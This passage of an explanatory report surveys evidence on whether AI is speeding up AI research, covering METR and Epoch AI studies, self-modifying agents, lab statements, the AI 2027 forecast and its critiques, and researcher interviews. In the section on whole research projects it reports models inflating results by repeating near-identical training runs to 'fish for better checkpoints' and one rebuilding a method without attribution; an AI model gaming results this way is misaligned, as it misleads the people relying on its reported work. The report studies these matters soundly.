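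METR could not simply repeat the trial, because by early 2026 many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. A pilot that November, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided this problem by comparing two AI models. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (giving a model extra training for a particular purpose). METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is unusually direct evidence that a better model makes some AI research faster, though it comes from a single task with an exact score.

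Company figures look more dramatic. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) estimated that eight times the code would multiply a researcher's output by between 2.3 and 2.7, assuming that AI helps most with the code that matters least. Even that estimate may be too high if AI writes longer programs to do the same job, or if engineers now produce a lot of code that contributes little to research.

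### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures a model's time horizon by testing it alone on tasks that METR has also timed skilled people doing. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at very long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours. The model may need only minutes, and it will still fail at some much shorter tasks.

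Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists a leading model for each year:

| Year | Model | Time horizon | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 8 times |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | 10 times |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours | 9 times |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 2 times, in a few months |

This is extremely fast growth, but the yearly increase stayed between eightfold and tenfold, as in an ordinary exponential. An accelerating loop would make the yearly increase rise. Over a longer period, the pace does seem to have risen. METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR replaced in November 2026.

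Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability around the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. These models learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. People devised that method, so the acceleration could have happened without AI's help. Epoch AI adds that the acceleration may be limited to subjects such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers used in training.

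Long horizons are also hard to measure. According to Understanding AI, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few that it reliably failed. Most of the important tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less (METR 2026). METR added longer tasks early in 2026 and much longer ones in November. In the title of the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". With a range this wide, researchers could easily miss the start of an acceleration or see one that was not there.

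### Whole research projects

A model's time horizon is weak evidence of whether it can do research, which also involves deciding what to try. Epoch AI tested this ability by asking AI systems to match SDPO, a recent human method they had never seen for training a model on its own earlier mistakes. It gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a good existing method to improve on (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of time on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, and no internet access.

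Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%, and even this gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Because scores vary by chance, repeating a useless method often enough and keeping the best score will look like progress. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training).

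Newer models did better, but probably because their training data included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. No model matched the original result, even when Epoch AI supplied the text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with the idea.

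The test covers only one invention, and it sets a high standard because most human attempts to invent a training method don't produce a published success like SDPO. An AI that achieves 15% of SDPO's gain could still be comparable to a fairly ordinary researcher, but a researcher who secretly fished for good results would be of little use.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human judges instead of a score. They gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central questions of two good unpublished papers, then had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on an answer that differs from their own. But these judges knew the questions better than almost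 any other reviewer could, and the agents could not have memorised the unpublished answers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that success on narrow, easily checked tasks had prompted premature speculation about self-improvement.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Agents at AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when their progress was easy to check, but did much worse when the work required strategic judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

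In September 2026, Live Science reported OpenAI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. This and the other AI proofs of that year show that AI can do original research at the highest level when a computer can check the answer. Much of AI research can be checked this way. It is easy to test whether a script runs faster or whether a small model scores higher after a change to its training, but much harder to check whether a line of work deserves a year of a laboratory's time. Epoch AI has divided a leading company's research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one. Repeating the ratings every few months would show whether the tasks that are hard to automate are becoming fewer or remain a lasting bottleneck.

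### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some researchers have built small versions of the whole loop. Zhang and colleagues sort these systems by the part that they change:

| Part that changes | Examples | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and working notes | Self-Refine, Reflexion | The model criticises its own answer and tries again |
| Memory and skills | SkillRL, AlphaApollo | The system builds up a library of tools and techniques |
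| The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training | GENOME | Variation and selection among small sets of added weights |
| The surrounding program | STOP, Gödel Agent, Darwin Gödel Machine | The system rewrites the code that tells the model what to do |

Output from Self-Refine stops improving after a few rounds. Without an outside check, models often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Systems that train on their own output are also at risk of model collapse, in which each generation trains on the previous one's output and produces less varied material.

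The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own code and tests each altered version on programming problems, keeping an archive of versions to build on. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. The 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine paper reported that 80 rounds raised the system's score on a test of repairing real software from 20% to 50%. The language model inside it stayed the same throughout, and people chose the test. Better tools and procedures can get more out of a fixed model, but presumably only up to a limit.

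A rising score also does not show that a system has become better at improving itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. An unchanged improver can produce better and better agents, much as a coach can train faster and faster runners without becoming a better coach. One test would be to give the first and eightieth versions the same program to improve, with the same resources, and compare their progress. This would directly test Chalmers's proportionality thesis on a small scale.

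Zhang and colleagues conclude that no system in use has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. These agents produce better successors, and the gains compound somewhat for a limited number of rounds before fading.

### Building the next model

AI has also helped to train full-sized models. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write programs and automatic tests score them, had cut the time needed to train Gemini by 1%. Gemini had therefore helped to build its own successor, though a saving of 1% would be unlikely to set off an intelligence explosion.

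The most important evidence since then comes from Anthropic. A METR team spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

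The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the latest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, but METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind at which AI does best.

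Outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%, the figure that matters most for the feedback loop.

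Anthropic's own statements changed quickly during the year. Its system card for Claude Mythos, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the overall speed-up "well short of" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that the factor was not yet two, while a private version of the same report called it plausible that the factor was already higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that she thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"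 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

Cotra also estimates how much more productive researchers must have become for overall progress to double. Suppose that half of ordinary progress comes from extra computing power and half from better software. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour. Labour must then become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate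 to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold productivity gain. The similarity to Cotra's estimate is encouraging, but METR's 2025 trial is a good reason not to rely on it.

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported. Its internal capability index was rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. FutureSearch notes that the model's documentation lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. Yet in an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement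 a major factor in its recent gains.

These statements may both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. AI could then produce a large share of the gains without progress speeding up. However, Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term loosely, and a remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than internal measurements.

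OpenAI has disclosed more about its plans and spending than about its results. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that he expected the company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. The 100-fold rise in the computing power behind its internal coding tools shows how heavily it uses AI for this work, but not how much faster its models are improving.

### A feedback loop or a bigger budget

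In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on its public capabilities index, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months of progress. The index does not measure what caused the gain, so the score alone cannot show whether self-improvement contributed.

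Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, as Cunningham and colleagues found. Doubling the computing power used for training should add about the same, because twice the efficiency means getting the same result from half the computing. Here are three imaginary years at an AI company:

| | Growth in training compute | Growth in software efficiency | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
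| Ordinary year | 3 times | 3 times | 14 points |
| Year of heavy spending | 9 times | 3 times | 21 points |
| Year of faster research | 3 times | 9 times | 21 points |

Someone who saw only the index could not tell the last two years apart. In the year of heavy spending, the company bought more chips. Even in the year of faster research, there might not have been a feedback loop, since the company might have hired more people or had one very good idea. To identify a loop, researchers need to know what went into the models as well as how well they performed. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data makes its study more informative than any public trend.

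Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into stages: a more capable model does more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a still more capable model. He thinks the study shows that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. The study also counts against the most pessimistic views about computing power, which imply that extra labour could never have doubled the pace of progress, though computing power could still become a bottleneck later. If AI did not cause the speed-up, Davidson argues, progress must have become easier for some other reason, such as new training methods, and the last stage of the loop would then be stronger than people thought. His argument holds as long as the extra progress did not come from extra inputs, a possibility METR says it ruled out.

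Davidson still calls the study only moderate evidence for an explosion, and that seems about right. Suppose the index rose by 14 points in one year and 28 in the next. If AI has doubled the speed of research and that speed now holds steady, the next two years will also bring 28 points each. If the loop is amplifying itself, they might bring 56 and then 112. The record so far fits both possibilities. Cotra finds that the acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year if it compounded, but calls that assumption a naive extrapolation.

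METR's pilot could help narrow this down because it measured how much more one generation of models speeds up research than another. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop sustains itself if each point on the index raises research productivity by about 15%. A 1.8-fold gain would reach that rate only if the two models were within about four points of each other and the rest of AI research sped up as much as the task in the pilot. Repeating the experiment with each new model, on less tidy tasks, would show whether the effect is growing.

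Measurements at one company could also miss part of the feedback loop. Burtsev shows that improvements can amplify each other across an industry even if they would fade within any single laboratory. One company's discovery gives another a better tool, and some of the benefit eventually returns to the first. This exchange is stronger when laboratories publish their research and let anyone download their models than when they keep them secret.

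### Sixty years without validation

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, late November 2025) argued that sixty years after Good's paper there were "exactly zero instances" of the phenomenon Good described. According to El Louadi, every experiment had brought modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off, and people had conceived every major advance in AI model design since 2023.

The first part is still true of the explosion itself, but it is weak evidence against Good because for nearly all of those sixty years no machine could do any useful AI research. The claim about experiments was too strong when El Louadi made it, since the Darwin Gödel Machine had already improved over many more than two cycles. METR has since found that AI probably accounts for most of a large acceleration at one company, which is hard to reconcile with El Louadi's classification of recursive self-improvement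 as unobserved.

El Louadi's two main pieces of data were also weaker than they looked. One is a line showing smooth AI progress from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden acceleration. El Louadi produced it by putting the growth of computing power into a formula that predicts performance from computing power, rather than by measuring performance. The line would have been smooth however much AI had contributed to its own improvement, so this sceptical argument also assumes its conclusion.

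Yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach full marks. The time horizons of leading models grew about ninefold in 2025.

Later evidence better supports El Louadi's point about who has the ideas. In Epoch AI's test a year later, only one original attempt improved on the starting method, and its gain came from techniques that people had already invented.

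## The AI 2027 forecast as a test case

*AI 2027* describes, month by month, how a fictional American company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence before the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the scenario with co-authors, and his group, the AI Futures Project, published it in April 2025. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The scenario came with supplements containing numerical forecasts and the code behind some of them. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the text, said in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the supplements turn it from a "cool story to research-backed debate contribution".

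The dates in the story did not come from the published models. Eli Lifland, another co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, which is the date by which he thought the event was as likely as not to have happened. They had mostly finished the story before METR published the time-horizon data that one of the models extrapolates. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for the story's first milestone had moved back to 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, though they still thought 2027 was the most likely single year. The dates could still be right, but the models can at most support them.

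### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the part of AI 2027 that describes an intelligence explosion, divides the explosion into four milestones. For each, it estimates how long people would need to reach the next one without AI's help, using a fixed stock of computers, and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Years for people alone to reach the next milestone | Speed-up of software research |
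|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaper | March 2027 | 4 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all of AI research | August 2027 | 19 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 95 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | | 2,000 times |

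On these middle estimates, people alone would need 118 years, and the speed-ups reduce that to about one. For example, getting from the second milestone to the third would take people alone 19 years, but it takes about 0.3 years if the speed-up rises smoothly from 25 to 250 along the way. The total time is inversely proportional to the speed-ups, so if they were all a fifth as large, the explosion would take about five years.

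The forecast therefore depends on how Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speed-ups. For the superhuman coder, they listed ways nearly free coding would help, such as running smaller experiments or catching bugs before they waste computing power. They guessed a range for the speed-up from each, multiplied the guesses to get 5.8, and settled on 5, which they describe as "just a guess".

The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected this figure because it "feels too high" and used two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. The estimate of 26 starts with researchers who work thirty times faster and so have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of their working time. To judge how much this would slow them down, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied mainly on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. The median answer was that with a tenth of the computing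 power, they would work at 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies. Whitfill and Wu studied the same bottleneck question using a decade of company spending records and could not settle it.

The figure of 24 starts from guesses by five current or former employees of leading companies, who thought a similar workforce would speed up progress by between 1.5 and 20 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. But both methods multiply by 2.5 to account for making every researcher as good as the best, and that number came from a survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The figure of 250 comes from the same survey, and the figure of 2,000 is extrapolated from the 250.

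The simulation treats all four speed-ups as exact, although the method that produced the estimate of 26 gave a 90% range of 8 to 139. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they did not have time to include this uncertainty. Even without it, their 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

They also calculate that their estimates imply a return to research of about 4, meaning each doubling of total research effort produces four doublings in the value of AI's work. Davidson's figure at the time was 1.2, just above the threshold for an explosion. They attribute the difference mainly to different intuitions about how much credit to give algorithms for entirely new abilities, as opposed to doing the same things more efficiently.

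### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when the superhuman coder will arrive. Their simpler model extends METR's time horizon until it is long enough for such a coder. Its main inputs are a mixture of measurement and opinion:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025, at 80% reliability | 15 minutes | Measured by METR |
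| Length of the first doubling | 4.5 months | Extrapolated from trends of between 2.5 and 7 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs, in working time | 10 years (Lifland) or 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Judgement |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% (Lifland) or 40% (Jurkovic) | Judgement |
| Speed-up of software research once the coder arrives | 8.5 times (Lifland) or 5.5 times (Jurkovic) | Judgement |

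The option of shrinking doublings has a large effect. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many of them fit into

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The starting horizon does not appear in this sum. Here is how long it takes to reach Lifland's ten years from two very different starting points, before adding any speed-up from AI doing research:

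| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 6 years | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 20 years | 45 months |

Making the starting AI sixty billion times worse delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by only eight months. The forecast is far more sensitive to the assumption that each doubling of the AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15%, after only 30. Yet Lifland and Jurkovic used exactly 10% in every simulation that included shrinking doubling times.

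Their preferred model starts instead from the date when AI reaches top human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for each remaining gap between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. The sizes of these gaps are mostly direct guesses.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, went through the code and pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) that the date when the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on its starting level. A Reddit user had already run the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, because in about half of the simulations the doublings do not get shorter. The measured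 horizon therefore affected the forecast as a whole, but had little effect on the early dates that made it famous.

titotal also found that a calculation prominent in the write-up had no direct effect on the results. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would reach the top human level. The simulation ignored the curve and used dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. Jurkovic's likeliest date fell outside the 80% range that the curve gave.

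The model matched the past poorly when titotal ran it backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic himself estimated that the tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster. The curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last also fitted the earlier time horizons poorly once titotal included the research speed-up.

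A better fit would not have narrowed the forecast much. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and they were almost identical over the past. One gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of only a few months. Under six different sets of assumptions about which data to trust, titotal's forecasts had superhuman coders arriving in less than a year, in ten years, or never.

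### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland replied within hours and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The AI Futures Project published a full answer in December 2025, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The strange result for 2022 came from a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, AI should have been speeding up software research by 1.87 times, but the code used 3.06. Fixing this made the median nine months later. This and other corrections, many suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

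With the bug fixed, the curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last fits past time horizons well. The forecasters admit that this was partly luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. They also admit that a graph they had circulated, which plotted new METR results beside the "AI 2027" curve, did not come from the model and contained a separate bug.

The forecasters kept the assumption that each doubling of task length takes less time than the last, and said they should have given it a probability above 45%. They hold this view partly because longer tasks depend more on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can manage a thousand-year project probably needs to learn little more to manage a two-thousand-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may require a lot of new knowledge. Redwood Research argues in *AIs can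 now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that doublings are already getting shorter for software that is easy to check, because an AI that keeps finding and fixing its own errors can work on a task of any length.

The other reason is that a superintelligence would beat people at tasks of every length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and steady doublings never reach infinity. This comes close to being circular, because it assumes that people will eventually build a superintelligence with finite computing power and software progress. Someone who doubts that has no reason to accept the curve. Someone who accepts the assumption can still think superintelligence is a century away, because the argument shows only that the doublings must shrink at some point. It doesn't support the 10% figure or the 2025 start. Lifland later estimated from his own coding experience how much easier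 each doubling becomes. His answers implied about 7% at horizons of hours to weeks and 30% at weeks to years, so the original curve bends too early.

The dispute was partly about how good a model must be before anyone bases decisions on it. titotal wanted strong theory or a good fit to data. Lifland replied that people deciding whether to go to law school, for example, have to make some assumption about AI, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. An outside review, *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, welcomed the substance of the critique but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Lifland's position is reasonable for someone who already has to choose, but it is a weaker defence of showing the model to a million people, many of whom would have taken the graphs for evidence.

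### The revised model and its dates

The group replaced both models on 31 December 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an "automated coder" replaces a company's entire coding staff. AI then improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher. After that, the outcome depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months, while in others the explosion stalls until more computing power is available. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, which he raised to 30% for other reasons. The middle estimate for this step had been a year in April 2025.

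The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. According to the group, improvements to the model changed their views more than any new evidence about AI did. That is awkward for a forecast presented as research, because it means that the original dates depended heavily on how its authors had set up the equations. The personal forecasts moved less, since Lifland had never fully trusted the first model:

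| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The spring figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and, for Lifland, from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that summer, moved the dates slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo's median was then close to what it had been when AI 2027 was published, but still more than a year later than the date in the story.

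### How the predictions turned out

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the story. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose surprisingly slowly compared with their prediction of 85% by mid-2025. If the 65% pace continued, the story's 2027 explosion would instead happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they expected it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

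The score depends on how they average. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58 to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They chose to group by category, which made them look worse. One of them later commented (2026) that this was arguably harsh, because the story had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, before METR's trial found that it slowed programmers down. This overestimate made the gain over the rest of the year look smaller than it was.

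A fully independent score is harder to find. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey designed around similar questions, but the AI Futures Project helped write it, and it tests the survey's forecasters rather than the AI 2027 scenario. In March 2026 a reader posted ChatGPT's estimate of 70%, but that estimate started from the authors' own 65%.

METR's time horizons offer a rough check on the simpler model. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, and ignoring any speed-up from AI research, the model gives about 1.9 hours a year later if doubling times shrink and about 1.6 hours if they stay constant. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic take the 80% horizon to be about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which gives 2.4 hours. Progress in the first year was therefore at least as fast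 as they expected, but METR's estimate is much too uncertain to show whether doubling times were shrinking. By March 2027 the two curves will differ by a factor of nearly four, which better tests might be able to detect.

The most relevant evidence for 2026 is how much AI speeds up research. The AI 2027 scenario requires software research to go five times faster by March 2027. Cotra reckons that the rough doubling of progress METR estimated at Anthropic would mean software improving two to three times as fast as before. The leading company may be about halfway to the first of the scenario's four speed-ups. That is much closer than most people would have guessed in April 2025, but only three months remain until March 2027.

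### Whether publishing the model helped

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted to make concrete predictions so that people could "evaluate years later who was right", and the AI Futures Project offered to bet against anyone who disagreed. Publishing the code let outsiders check the forecast sooner. Within about two months they had found a bug that changed the forecast by nine months and a calculation that the simulation never used. No one could have found problems like these in Good's paragraph or Bostrom's equation.

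It also let people measure how much the forecast depends on the disputed assumption that doubling times shrink. Lifland's corrected models gave superhuman coders a 25 to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Without that assumption, the chance was much lower but still above 10%, because the model also assumes that AI speeds up research. A sceptic who rejects shrinking doubling times therefore needs separate arguments against the rest of the forecast.

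The prediction of the explosion itself has been tested much less. Nearly everything that critics checked concerns the years before the superhuman coder, and the forecast could be right about those years and wrong about what follows. The later speed-ups, of 25, 250 and 2,000 times, are for machines that nobody has built, and the range for superintelligence runs from 2027 to beyond 2100, so almost no result could refute it. The first real test will come when an AI can do all of a company's coding. If research then goes five times faster and keeps accelerating, Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses will have been good ones. If it settles at twice the old pace, the first speed-up will have been smaller than the one-year explosion requires.

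## What AI researchers think, and why laboratories and universities differ

Kokotajlo and Lifland based several of their speed-up estimates on guesses from a few acquaintances. Other researchers have gathered expert opinion more widely, through long interviews, large surveys and panels of forecasters. Most respondents think an intelligence explosion is possible, but they disagree greatly about how likely it is. Staff at the leading companies tend to take it more seriously than academics do.

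### Twenty-five interviews

The most detailed study is Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the remaining five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

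They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics like recursive self-improvement, and eight through workshops at two major conferences. The other ten came through personal contacts or recommendations from participants, who were asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. This produced a good range of views but not a representative sample. Many of those interviewed already worked on related subjects, and a training programme in AI safety research funded the study.

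The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, which then does the same "faster and better than the last time", until the process no longer needs people. The paper describes the result in one place as "exponential growth in AI capabilities" and in the interview script as explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". Some measures of AI capability have grown exponentially for years without an explosion, so a participant could easily accept the first description and reject the second.

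The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before asking whether participants expected an explosion, the interviewers asked whether they had read *AI 2027*, and summarised it for those who did not know it. People who have just heard a story about AI taking over its own development may find the idea easier to believe.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 16 interviews, participants gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, so at least 11 people did both. The two views are compatible, because a large speed-up could bring other dangers forward without becoming an explosion. In 18 interviews, participants described automated research as a risk that makes all the others worse, because faster progress would make them arrive sooner.

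Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. The doubts were mostly about limits such as computing power, which came up in 11 interviews, and data, which came up in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce as many ideas as anyone wants.

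The reasons participants gave are more informative than the exact counts, which call for some caution. One researcher categorized the answers without a second person to check them, and used Claude to classify participants for the charts. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced research systems for internal use, but according to the body of the paper, only half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to do so.

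### Inside and outside the companies

Most participants at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce a "paradigm shifting" idea, partly because nobody can reliably recognise one in advance.

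People with experience at the companies explained the difference mainly by what they had seen. One former employee said that insiders remember what AI was like two and four years earlier, along with the objections people raised at the time, which "just turned out to be false". All the current employees reported regular discussions of recursive self-improvement at work, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions.

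Academics described a much more sceptical culture. One professor said that a person who does not criticise an idea seems not to know enough about it. Decades of broken promises about AI have given academics some reason to be sceptical. But a PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing their funding.

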